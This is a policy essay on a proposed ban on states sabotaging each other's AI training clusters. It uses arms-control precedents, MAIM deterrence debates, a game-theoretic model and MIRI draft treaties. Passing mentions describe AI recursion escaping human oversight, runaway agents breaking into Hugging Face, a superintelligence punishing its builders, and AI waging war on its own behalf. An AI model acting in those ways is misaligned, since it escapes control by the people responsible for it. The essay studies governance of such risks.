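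The clearest warning of how hard it can be to establish a violation comes from an accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found this credible, since people do catch anthrax from infected animals. The dispute lasted more than a decade. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to interview families in the city. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and weather records pointed to a release on 2 April. Two local pathologists had also hidden tissue samples from the security police.

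The Sverdlovsk case closely resembles a suspicious training failure. A secret military activity caused harm that looked like an ordinary fault, the suspect state offered a natural explanation, and outsiders could not refute it without access to the site. Once independent scientists could talk to witnesses and see records, they needed only short visits to work out what had happened. If inspectors had been able to visit in 1979, they might have settled the cause within weeks, and the Soviet Union would have found it much harder to deny the rest of its programme. Of the five cases, this one most strongly supports third-party checking.

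Reciprocity did not restrain the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States could not have answered in kind. It could have punished the Soviet Union in many other ways, but it did not know enough to do so until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. An inspection system might have shown them otherwise and removed their best excuse for cheating.

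Inspectors might not have found Biopreparat without defectors. American and British teams visited several of its sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the programme was offensive, but the defector Pasechnik had told their governments where to look. The United States raised a similar doubt in July 2001, when it rejected a draft agreement on inspections after more than six years of negotiations. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would raise the same objections. Russia became the first state to use the procedure for complaints to the Security Council in 2022, when it accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

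A sabotage ban would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention in one respect, because sabotage has a victim, who has logs and damaged machines and can invite an investigator in. Soviet anthrax production hurt nobody abroad, so no foreign victim could raise the alarm. The convention also bans possessing the weapons, but a sabotage ban could not usefully ban possessing attack software, because inspectors cannot reliably find it. The part of a sabotage ban that most resembles the convention is a prohibition on planting hidden access in power and cooling controls, which a state could violate for years before anyone suffered harm.

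### The Obama–Xi pledge

By 2015, American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole designs and business plans to benefit Chinese companies. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge still allowed ordinary spying on governments and armies. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, and set up a ministerial dialogue to review how well the exchanges worked, along with a hotline.

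The best-known measure of the result comes from *Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. The company tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them against American organisations. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, which at first sight suggests that the promise worked.

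Most of the decline, though, came before the promise. FireEye dated it from the middle of 2014, more than a year before Xi's visit, and gave several explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and taking control of hackers who had been stealing on the side. Mandiant's exposure of APT1 in 2013 had embarrassed Beijing, and in May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers. In the weeks before the summit, officials also told the press that Obama was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. FireEye treated the pledge as one step in a longer change.

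FireEye could only count the attacks it detected, so the fall from 60 to ten could mean that the hackers attacked less often or that they got better at hiding. FireEye thought that the remaining groups had become more focused and careful. In October 2015 its competitor CrowdStrike reported that hackers it tied to the Chinese government had tried to break into several American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the next day. Both companies may have been right, since a few attempts in those weeks are compatible with a large decline over three years.

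The two governments also tested their promise to answer requests. American officials had privately blamed the Chinese state for the theft of millions of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management. In December 2015, China's state news agency reported that an investigation had found the break-in was criminal rather than state-sponsored. China had replied on time, but American officials could not check the answer, and many doubted it.

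By 2018 the United States had concluded that China was no longer honoring its 2015 commitment. In March the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese intrusions into American companies' networks had continued. In December, prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies as members of APT10, a group that worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated the commitment. China called the accusations fabricated. The two countries were by then in a trade war, which gave China less reason to comply and the United States more reason to find a violation. A neutral body could have helped establish whether China had broken the commitment or the United States had overstated the evidence, by publishing its own count of intrusions and its own assessment of the APT10 evidence.

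The pledge suggests that a sabotage ban would depend more on pressure than on trust. Intrusions fell while China faced indictments and the prospect of sanctions, and the United States found violations after relations had broken down. By its own account, the United States did not steal secrets for its companies, so it had no matching restraint to withdraw. The pledge also covered theft, which a sabotage ban would leave out. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its purpose, which is very hard to prove. If a Chinese agency copied the weights of an American model, it could say that it wanted to assess a military threat, even if Chinese companies later used the file. Under a ban on damage, investigators would at least not have to establish who profited.

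### Biden's list

In May 2021, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang forced the company that runs Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel on the US East Coast, to shut it down for several days. When they met in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave Putin a list of the 16 sectors that US policy already defined as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, finance, health care, food and information technology. He said they should be off limits to attack, "period", by cyberattack or any other means. Putin did not publicly accept the list. He denied that Russia was behind the attacks, and the two agreed only that experts would hold talks.

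A test came on 2 July, when the gang REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, up to 1,500 businesses worldwide. A week later, Biden called Putin to demand action against criminals in Russia. REvil's websites disappeared four days after the call, for reasons neither government explained, but returned in September. That month another gang, BlackMatter, locked the computers of NEW Cooperative, an Iowa farmers' group. The cooperative's negotiators objected that food was on the list of critical infrastructure, but the gang replied that the cooperative did not meet its definition. Because the list named only sectors, criminals could decide which businesses in them were critical. A list of named sites would largely avoid this problem.

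Russia acted once, in January 2022, when its security service announced that it had raided 14 members of REvil at Washington's request. Some American officials saw this as a result of the Geneva talks, while others suspected a gesture to gain leverage as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine. Russia invaded six weeks later, and the talks on cybercrime ended before anyone could tell which view was right. In January 2024 hackers made a water tank overflow in the small Texas town of Muleshoe. The damage was slight, but water was on Biden's list, and Mandiant later linked the online group that claimed the attack to Russian military intelligence.

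The list covered so much of the American economy that Russia could hardly have honoured it without giving up almost all cyberattacks on the United States. Critics also complained that naming 16 sectors seemed to permit attacks on everything else. Russia supplied no list of its own and got nothing in return for restraint. The India–Pakistan agreement, by contrast, covers one kind of site, requires both sides to hand over lists on the same day, and gives both the same protection.

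The list was also not much of a promise. Biden told reporters in Geneva that if Russia violated these basic norms, the United States would respond "in a cyber way", and that he had asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from his oil fields. To the extent the list worked, it did so because Putin knew what the United States might punish. Washington or Beijing could issue a similar list for its training clusters without a treaty, a neutral body or the other's consent, but it would protect them only as far as the other side believed the threat of retaliation.

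## Restraint enforced by the threat of retaliation

Biden backed his list only with a warning that the United States would respond in kind, and a sabotage ban without a neutral third party would depend on a similar warning. Most writing on deterrence and AI, however, concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project because the project is becoming too powerful, even if the rival has attacked nobody. Under a ban, a state would threaten to punish a rival only for sabotage, and the rival could train any model it liked. The same malware could carry out either threat, but if the United States wrecked a cluster in Inner Mongolia because the model on it was too capable, it would be carrying out MAIM and breaking the ban.

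Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use this difference to answer MAIM's critics. Hendrycks, who helped to propose MAIM, directs the research centre where Khoja works. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States acted without waiting for Iran to use a bomb. They conclude that MAIM does not need attribution, because a laboratory that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. A victim of sabotage that wants to uphold a ban, by contrast, has to know whom to punish.

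| | MAIM | Punishment under a sabotage ban |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the threat | A rival's AI project comes close to dominance | A rival commits sabotage |
| What the threatening state must detect | How capable the rival's AI is | Damage to its own systems |
| Whether it must identify an attacker | No | Yes |
| Effect of well-defended clusters | They weaken the threat | They make cheating less rewarding |

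### How MAIM is meant to work

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* breaks the case for MAIM into four steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. First, the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every task, could dominate everyone else. Second, China would rather risk a war than accept American domination. Third, the United States would rather slow down its AI development than fight that war. Fourth, both countries therefore hold back, which preserves the balance of power.

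The two countries' best models are probably only months apart, so the argument depends on showing why a small lead would become decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja's explanation is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. A country that started one might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Humans would also have little oversight of the process, so even the country's allies would have to worry about it losing control. Wildeford and Delaney are not convinced that a lead would mean domination, because a rival might steal the weights or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable.

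MAIM also assumes that AI projects are easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues' ranking of attacks, from spying to physical strikes, also serves as an "escalation ladder" for a state that wants to stop a project. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI are at the top. For example, if American intelligence learned that a Chinese laboratory was using thousands of AI agents to design their own successor, the United States might first make the laboratory's chips fail more often. If the work continued, it might openly shut off the cooling, and only then threaten a missile strike. Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down and shows the attacker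 whether a milder measure is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make this process more predictable. Rivals would discuss in advance which AI projects they consider intolerable, tie any threat of sabotage to stated security interests, and move towards mutual inspection. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues add that data centres should be far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Safety would then depend on each country deliberately leaving its most valuable AI projects exposed to its main rival. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect this arrangement to last, but they hope it would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

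### The critics and the reply

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's view and not the institute's, lists seven conditions that must hold for a threat to deter. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line. The threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and must have both the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the rival must care about such harm at all. According to the essay, MAIM is weakest on the red line and the means to act.

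A government practising MAIM has to know how far its rival's AI has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres may mislead it, because better algorithms can partly replace both. Senior American officials admitted they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after spending far less than American companies had on comparable models. A government could just as easily overestimate its rival. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence.

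The commentary adds that research happens at many sites, that a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it, and that spying can itself provoke a crisis or help the spies' own country catch up. Each government would also know that the other might misread the situation and attack, which would tempt both to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, since governments would be just as frightened and badly informed without MAIM. Inspections would help, but the MIRI essay argues that obtaining them by threatening sabotage is circular. A state can't tie that threat to a red line until it can see whether its rival has crossed it, and it needs inspections to see that. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. However, AI Frontiers expects espionage to fall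 short.

A sabotage ban is less demanding because it does not require the victim to judge how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence. The victim does have to notice damage to its own cluster, which is difficult.

**Unclear red lines.** In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI development, so a country could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. According to the MIRI essay, even an intelligence recursion would probably not be a usable red line. A company that lets AI systems write most of its software is already close to letting them do its research, and a model that programs better is also likely to be better at AI research, even if its developers did not intend it. Developers often cannot predict what a new model can do, and further training or better tools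 can extend its abilities after an inspector has tested it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections in which a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. If talks failed, a state could use an early, mild act of sabotage to warn its rival that it had gone too far.

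The power grid is only partial evidence that threats of retaliation work. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had been targeting American critical infrastructure for almost two years when Microsoft exposed it, so a vague threat may have prevented a blackout but not the preparations for one. The same could happen under a sabotage ban. Destroying a cluster would be a clear breach, but a state could move toward sabotage in small steps by planting hidden access without using it.

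**Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could deter the attacks on which MAIM depends. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expected this, it would ignore their threats to attack. Both countries also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM would work only if they thought almost the reverse.

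Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry more about mistakes, such as a government firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training its most advanced model there. MAIM also works only if the people in charge on both sides already believe in it, and one person who does not is enough to set off a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that deterrence would encourage countries to build AI systems that seek power over an adversary, though they concede that countries might do so anyway.

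Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from superintelligence, which gives states a reason to attack whether or not anyone has a theory about it. They argue that agreeing on known steps for escalation would at least slow it. They also expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, noting that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept the comparison. They think a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot determine whether a race or MAIM would raise it more. But this defends MAIM only against an unrestrained race, and two governments that had agreed on a ban would have a third option.

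**Hardened or dispersed projects.** According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a checkpoint from before the damage. Even Stuxnet left most of Iran's centrifuges intact. An attack on a country's AI chips would have to spread across clusters with different hardware and owners, and any owner who noticed it could switch off the power. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. By the essay's own account, this is a small sample.

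A delay may be too weak a threat against a government that believes it could win permanent dominance. The threatening state would then have to threaten targets other than AI, which is far more dangerous. Good defences could also lead to more dangerous threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a project became immune to hackers and infiltrators, its rivals could attack it only with missiles. They also expect MAIM to become less effective, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers train advanced models without huge data centres.

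Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A country that hardened its data centres would spend time and money it could have put into research. If it did so while ignoring warnings and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. The first point is convincing. The second treats defence as a sign of aggression, but a company has good reason to defend its cluster against thieves and, since the break-in at Hugging Face, against runaway AI agents.

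*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient instead of leaving it vulnerable. Resilience suits a sabotage ban much better than vulnerability does, because a state that has promised not to attack a cluster cannot reasonably object when the cluster's owner protects it.

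### Stokes's report on intervening against China

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, brings these arguments closer to practical planning. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, exists or is about to. It divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China. He also wants it to track AI progress more closely, prepare to steal or copy AGI if China gets there first, and open diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI.

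Stokes disagrees with MAIM's first premise. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He also warns that the four phases could blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment or if nobody can observe it. If he is right on both counts, a government would gain less from attacking a rival's project and would find it harder to know when to attack.

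Press coverage focused on the attacks Stokes considers. A country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes argues that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as activity below the threshold of war, while bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*. He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he wants Washington to work out what intelligence would justify each measure. The published recommendation is to study intervention in an exercise, although TechRadar's headline makes it sound like a call for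 air strikes.

The reaction in Beijing shows that this distinction may matter little to the target country. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It promised that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed, but did not say how China would respond to an attack.

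For a sabotage ban, the remark about cyberattacks is more worrying than the one about bombs. Reciprocal deterrence fails when a potential attacker expects to go unpunished, and Stokes thinks an attacker could realistically expect that with cyberattacks, which are the hardest kind of attack to detect.

### A model of a ban upheld by punishment

A repeated game, in which the same two states face the same choice year after year, can show how strong the threat of punishment must be. Each year, both decide whether to keep the ban. Five quantities matter to each state:

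- c is what a year of mutual restraint is worth to it, compared with a year in which both sides sabotage each other.
- g is the extra amount it would gain, once, by secretly sabotaging the other.
- δ is how much it cares about next year relative to this year. At 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit now.
- d is the chance that its rival catches it in a year when it cheats.
- f is the chance of a false alarm in a year when it does not cheat.

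Any alarm, true or false, ends the ban for good, and afterwards both states get nothing from it. Let V be the total value of keeping the ban honestly. The state receives c this year, and with probability 1 − f the ban survives into the next year, when it is again worth V:

V = c + δ(1 − f)V, so V = c / (1 − δ(1 − f))

If the state cheats this year and then goes back to honesty, it receives c + g now, and the ban survives with probability 1 − d. Cheating is therefore worth c + g + δ(1 − d)V in total. Honesty is at least as good when

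g ≤ δ(d − f)c / (1 − δ(1 − f))

The difference d − f appears because an honest state also risks losing the ban, so the penalty for cheating is only the added risk. The table shows the largest gain from cheating that the threat can deter when a year of restraint is worth 1.

| Case | δ | d | f | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Poor detection | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
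| No false alarms | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| More sensitive alarm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Impatient government | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

In the starting case, where the rival catches about half of all sabotage, a state would resist a gain worth up to 2.8 years of restraint. If the rival caught only one act in five, the state would cheat even for a gain worth less than one year. Catching a cheat means both noticing the sabotage and blaming the right state. A victim that noticed 70% of attacks and traced 70% of those correctly would catch about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), roughly the rate in the starting case.

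The last row may be the most important for AI. A government that expects the race to end within a year or two has little reason to value the ban's later years, so the threat of losing them deters it much less. If it also believes that one successful attack could decide the race, g may be larger than any limit in the table. MAIM's premises therefore make a ban harder to sustain, because if superintelligence is close and brings lasting dominance, governments have the most to gain from cheating when they care least about future restraint. A ban is easier to sustain under Stokes's more modest view of what AGI would bring.

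Owners can reduce the gain from sabotage with backups, spare chips and better security. Similarly, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that agreements to limit AI development will be most stable when defecting first does the least to improve a state's chance of winning the race.

Suppose only the United States defended its clusters, well enough to halve the harm from Chinese sabotage. The United States would then become the more likely cheater. China would gain less from cheating, but its restraint would be worth perhaps half as much to the United States. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter the United States from cheating only for gains of up to 1.4, down from 2.8, while attacking China would be as profitable as before. A country with few clusters also has less reason to comply, because it has little to lose if sabotage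 resumes. If its rival's restraint were worth only 0.3 a year to it, the threat would deter it only for gains of up to about 0.8.

### What better evidence is worth

In the model, lowering the false alarm rate f by one percentage point always helps more than raising the detection rate d by one, even though raising d is the more obvious purpose of verification. Eliminating false alarms in the starting case would raise the limit from 2.8 to 4.5. To match that through better detection alone, the victim would have to catch about 78% of sabotage instead of 50%. This favours using a neutral third party even if it never identifies a culprit, because an investigator who can prove that a chip wore out prevents the ban from ending over a fault.

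A government that does without such a body may become more suspicious. In the fourth row of the table, it catches 70% of sabotage instead of 50%, but wrongly blames its rival in one year out of five instead of one in 20. The limit falls to 1.6. The rival has less to lose by cheating, because the ban will probably collapse soon whatever it does. This is a practical danger because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. If a state treated every suspicious fault as a breach, d and f would both approach 1 and the threat would deter almost nothing.

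Even in the starting case, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, a ban that both sides kept perfectly would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95¹⁰).

The two states could soften the punishment by suspending the ban after an alarm instead of ending it permanently. If the ban resumed after five years, keeping it would be worth 8.4 to an honest state instead of 6.9, because a false alarm would no longer end it for good. But a state that cheated would also benefit when the ban resumed, so the largest gain from sabotage that the threat could deter would fall from 2.8 to 1.4. A long suspension makes sense if the evidence is good, but a short one is better if the states often mistake faults for attacks.

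Collecting better evidence can also endanger the state being monitored. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the security of the state that allows it. Suppose inspections raised the chance of catching sabotage from 20% to 50%, but exposed secrets, which reduced the value of restraint to each state from 1 to 0.8 a year. The limit would then be about 2.2, still well above the 0.9 without inspections. Inspections would stop helping if exposing secrets removed more than two-thirds of the value of restraint.

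*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts a similar ceiling on verification spending in a game about limits on AI. Each country prefers mutual restraint to a race, but would always do better by advancing if nobody were monitoring. Neither will pay more for verification than it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The game has a single round and no later punishment, so monitoring alone has to deter cheating. Under a sabotage ban, the prospect of losses in later years can also deter violations, provided both sides expect their dealings to continue.

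### Penalties other than sabotage

So far, the penalty has been that both countries go back to sabotaging each other. A ban that forbids sabotage even in retaliation, and stays in force after a breach, rules this out. The victim must impose some other cost, P, and if the offender pays it a year later, the condition becomes

g ≤ δ(d − f)P

With the starting values, P has to be about 2.5 times the gain from cheating, or about 7.4 times if the victim catches only 20% of sabotage. To deter as well as the collapse of the ban would, a penalty has to harm the offender as much as losing the benefits of 6.9 years of restraint.

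Economic sanctions might be costly enough to deter sabotage, but the United States has already used some of them. Its export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and a penalty already in force cannot deter a breach. Washington would have to keep some measures in reserve, or relax existing ones and promise to restore them if China cheated. The MIRI essay suggests studying this kind of mixture of threats, inducements and a share in AI's benefits. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep them up for years. They would hurt an offender much more if a neutral finding of a breach persuaded other countries to join in.

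Publicly exposing an attacker is easier for the victim than other forms of retaliation, but it is usually weaker. The accused government can deny everything, as China did over Volt Typhoon, and accuse its accuser of fabrication. Exposure does more harm when the victim publishes the attacker's methods as well as its name, because companies can then fix the flaws that the malware used, even if nobody believes the accusation. An agency that had planned to use the same flaws against 20 other targets would lose a lot, while one that had built its malware for a single cluster would lose hardly anything.

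Compensation has an advantage over both because one state's payment goes to the other. If both states were equally likely to be falsely accused, their mistaken payments would roughly cancel out over many years, and the ban would be worth 10 to each instead of 6.9. Neither would pay more than 10 to stay in the ban, so compensation could deter gains of up to about 4, compared with 2.8 when any alarm ends the ban. But a state that profits from accusations has a reason to invent them, so compensation needs a judge more than any other penalty does.

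All three penalties could also affect a country with few clusters. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a state with a weak AI programme that might consider preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Threatening to sabotage Russian training runs would do little to deter such a government, but sanctions on its oil or banks might.

A promise not to retaliate in kind would be as hard to verify as the rest of the ban. A victim of covert sabotage could covertly sabotage the offender's cluster in return, and a state considering cheating would have to allow for this even if the treaty prohibited it. But covert retaliation would be a weak deterrent. The offender might blame the failure on faulty chips, or recognise the sabotage but not the reason for it, and treat it as the first attack.

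## When attack is also the penalty for breaking limits on AI

Sanctions and compensation may be enough to punish a state that has damaged a rival's cluster. Some researchers doubt that they would stop a state from training an AI that nobody can control, and want governments to be able to destroy the cluster first. A sabotage ban would prohibit such an attack. If the United States and China promised both to limit their training runs and never to attack each other's clusters, a government that exceeded the limits could invoke the ban to protect its clusters from attack.

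### Plans that keep the option of attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the best-known version of the idea in *Time* magazine in 2023. He called for an international halt to frontier AI development whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as quoted in MIRI's essay on MAIM.

Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, treat MAIM as one version of a "Threat of Sabotage" regime. They think its success depends largely on breakout time, the time a state would need to go secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. If that takes two months and its rivals need three to notice and respond, the threat fails. States could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. They could also agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Even so, the threat might lose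 force over time, because each act of sabotage shows the victim which weakness to repair. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this regime as high and would prefer states to move to a verified agreement.

MIRI has drafted such an agreement, which also relies on attack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit on operations, and 10,000 would take about three days.

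Article XII of the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The member would need "credible evidence" that a state, member or not, was building or about to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. The actions would have to be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, come after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, though it could delay this for security. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and a council would review the attack afterwards.

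Scher and colleagues concede that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They spell theirs out because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and because written conditions may prevent misuse. They also cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A state that left their agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Other states could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

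The draft makes it easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. An inspection at short notice needs the consensus of the council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A state can attack without anyone's approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly corrects this. Its council would have 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a majority could order an inspection. But it also lets each state decide whether to attack.

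That version also presumes that anyone who trains above the ceiling without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to prove only the size of the run, not its purpose, which is much easier but would expose fairly ordinary projects to attack. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues defend a low ceiling on the grounds that nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Those are good reasons to forbid the run but weaker reasons to bomb the building. An attack on a run barely over the ceiling might also fail the draft's proportionality test.

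### Plans that punish without attacking

Other plans to limit AI would be compatible with a sabotage ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) left enforcement to an agency that governments had yet to negotiate. In Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI proposed an international ban on superintelligence, with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as possible responses to a state that ignored it. He did not mention attacks. His argument relies on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips, which lets a few countries slow a project by refusing to sell to it. Refusing to sell would work less well against a country that already had enough chips or could make its own.

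In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that states and companies agree publicly that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gain. He expects a future superintelligence to carry out the punishment. If it shared human values and knew of the agreement, perhaps from its training data, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or might punish them. A government would then have less to gain by cheating. Manheim argues that if the superintelligence did not care about the agreement, its builders could not trust it and would be even more foolish to proceed.

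The proposal needs no inspectors and gives nobody a reason to bomb anything. But it would deter only a government that believed its AI would judge it by other people's standards, and the government most likely to cheat is one that expects its AI simply to obey orders. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems right.

### The case for protecting every cluster

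The strongest reason to forbid even well-meant attacks is that one could start a war between nuclear powers. Suppose an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war would be equally bad. An attack on a suspected cluster then reduces the total danger only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is less than

p × r × s

where p is the chance that the cluster really is training a forbidden model, r the chance that this model would cause a catastrophe, and s the chance that the attack would prevent it. Say that p is 70% and s is 50%, because sabotage often only delays a project. Someone who puts r at 90% should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 32%. Someone who puts it at 1% should accept no more than 0.35%. Two governments could therefore agree on everything about the building and still disagree about whether attacking it was responsible or reckless. No inspector could settle the matter, because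 r is a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist.

Allowing attacks on projects that break the limits would also weaken the protection of projects that comply. Suppose investigators traced the corruption of a permitted training run in Texas to Chinese hackers. If the sabotage ban had an exception for dangerous projects, China could reply that it had credible evidence of a forbidden model. Investigators would then have to examine what the American company was training, and the company would have to reveal its most secret work to clear itself. A ban without exceptions avoids this because the attack would be a violation whatever the cluster was doing.

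Scher and colleagues count the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites among the precedents for Protective Actions. Both attacks also disrupted inspections. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing began and did not return for almost four years. The bombing was not the only cause of their absence, since Iraq had obstructed them for years. Within weeks of the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and the agency's inspectors left the country. A government that destroys one suspected cluster may lose the ability to inspect all the others.

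These precedents also include no treaty that authorised attacks in advance. States sometimes bombed reactors, but they never promised to tolerate such attacks. A commenter under *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a version of Yudkowsky's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that governments signed no such agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and thought that one for AI would be incendiary.

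Carayannis and Draper (2022) argue in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* that a superintelligence would be most dangerous in a world where war is still normal, because a state might use it to seek global domination or the superintelligence might wage war on its own behalf. If they are right, an attack meant to prevent a dangerous AI could help create the conditions in which one would do the most harm.

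### Whether the law allows a preventive attack

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, asks how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Much depends on whether the attack counts as force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. A missile strike clearly counts, and many lawyers would include a cyberattack that physically destroys equipment, as Stuxnet did. Switching off a cluster's network for a day probably would not count.

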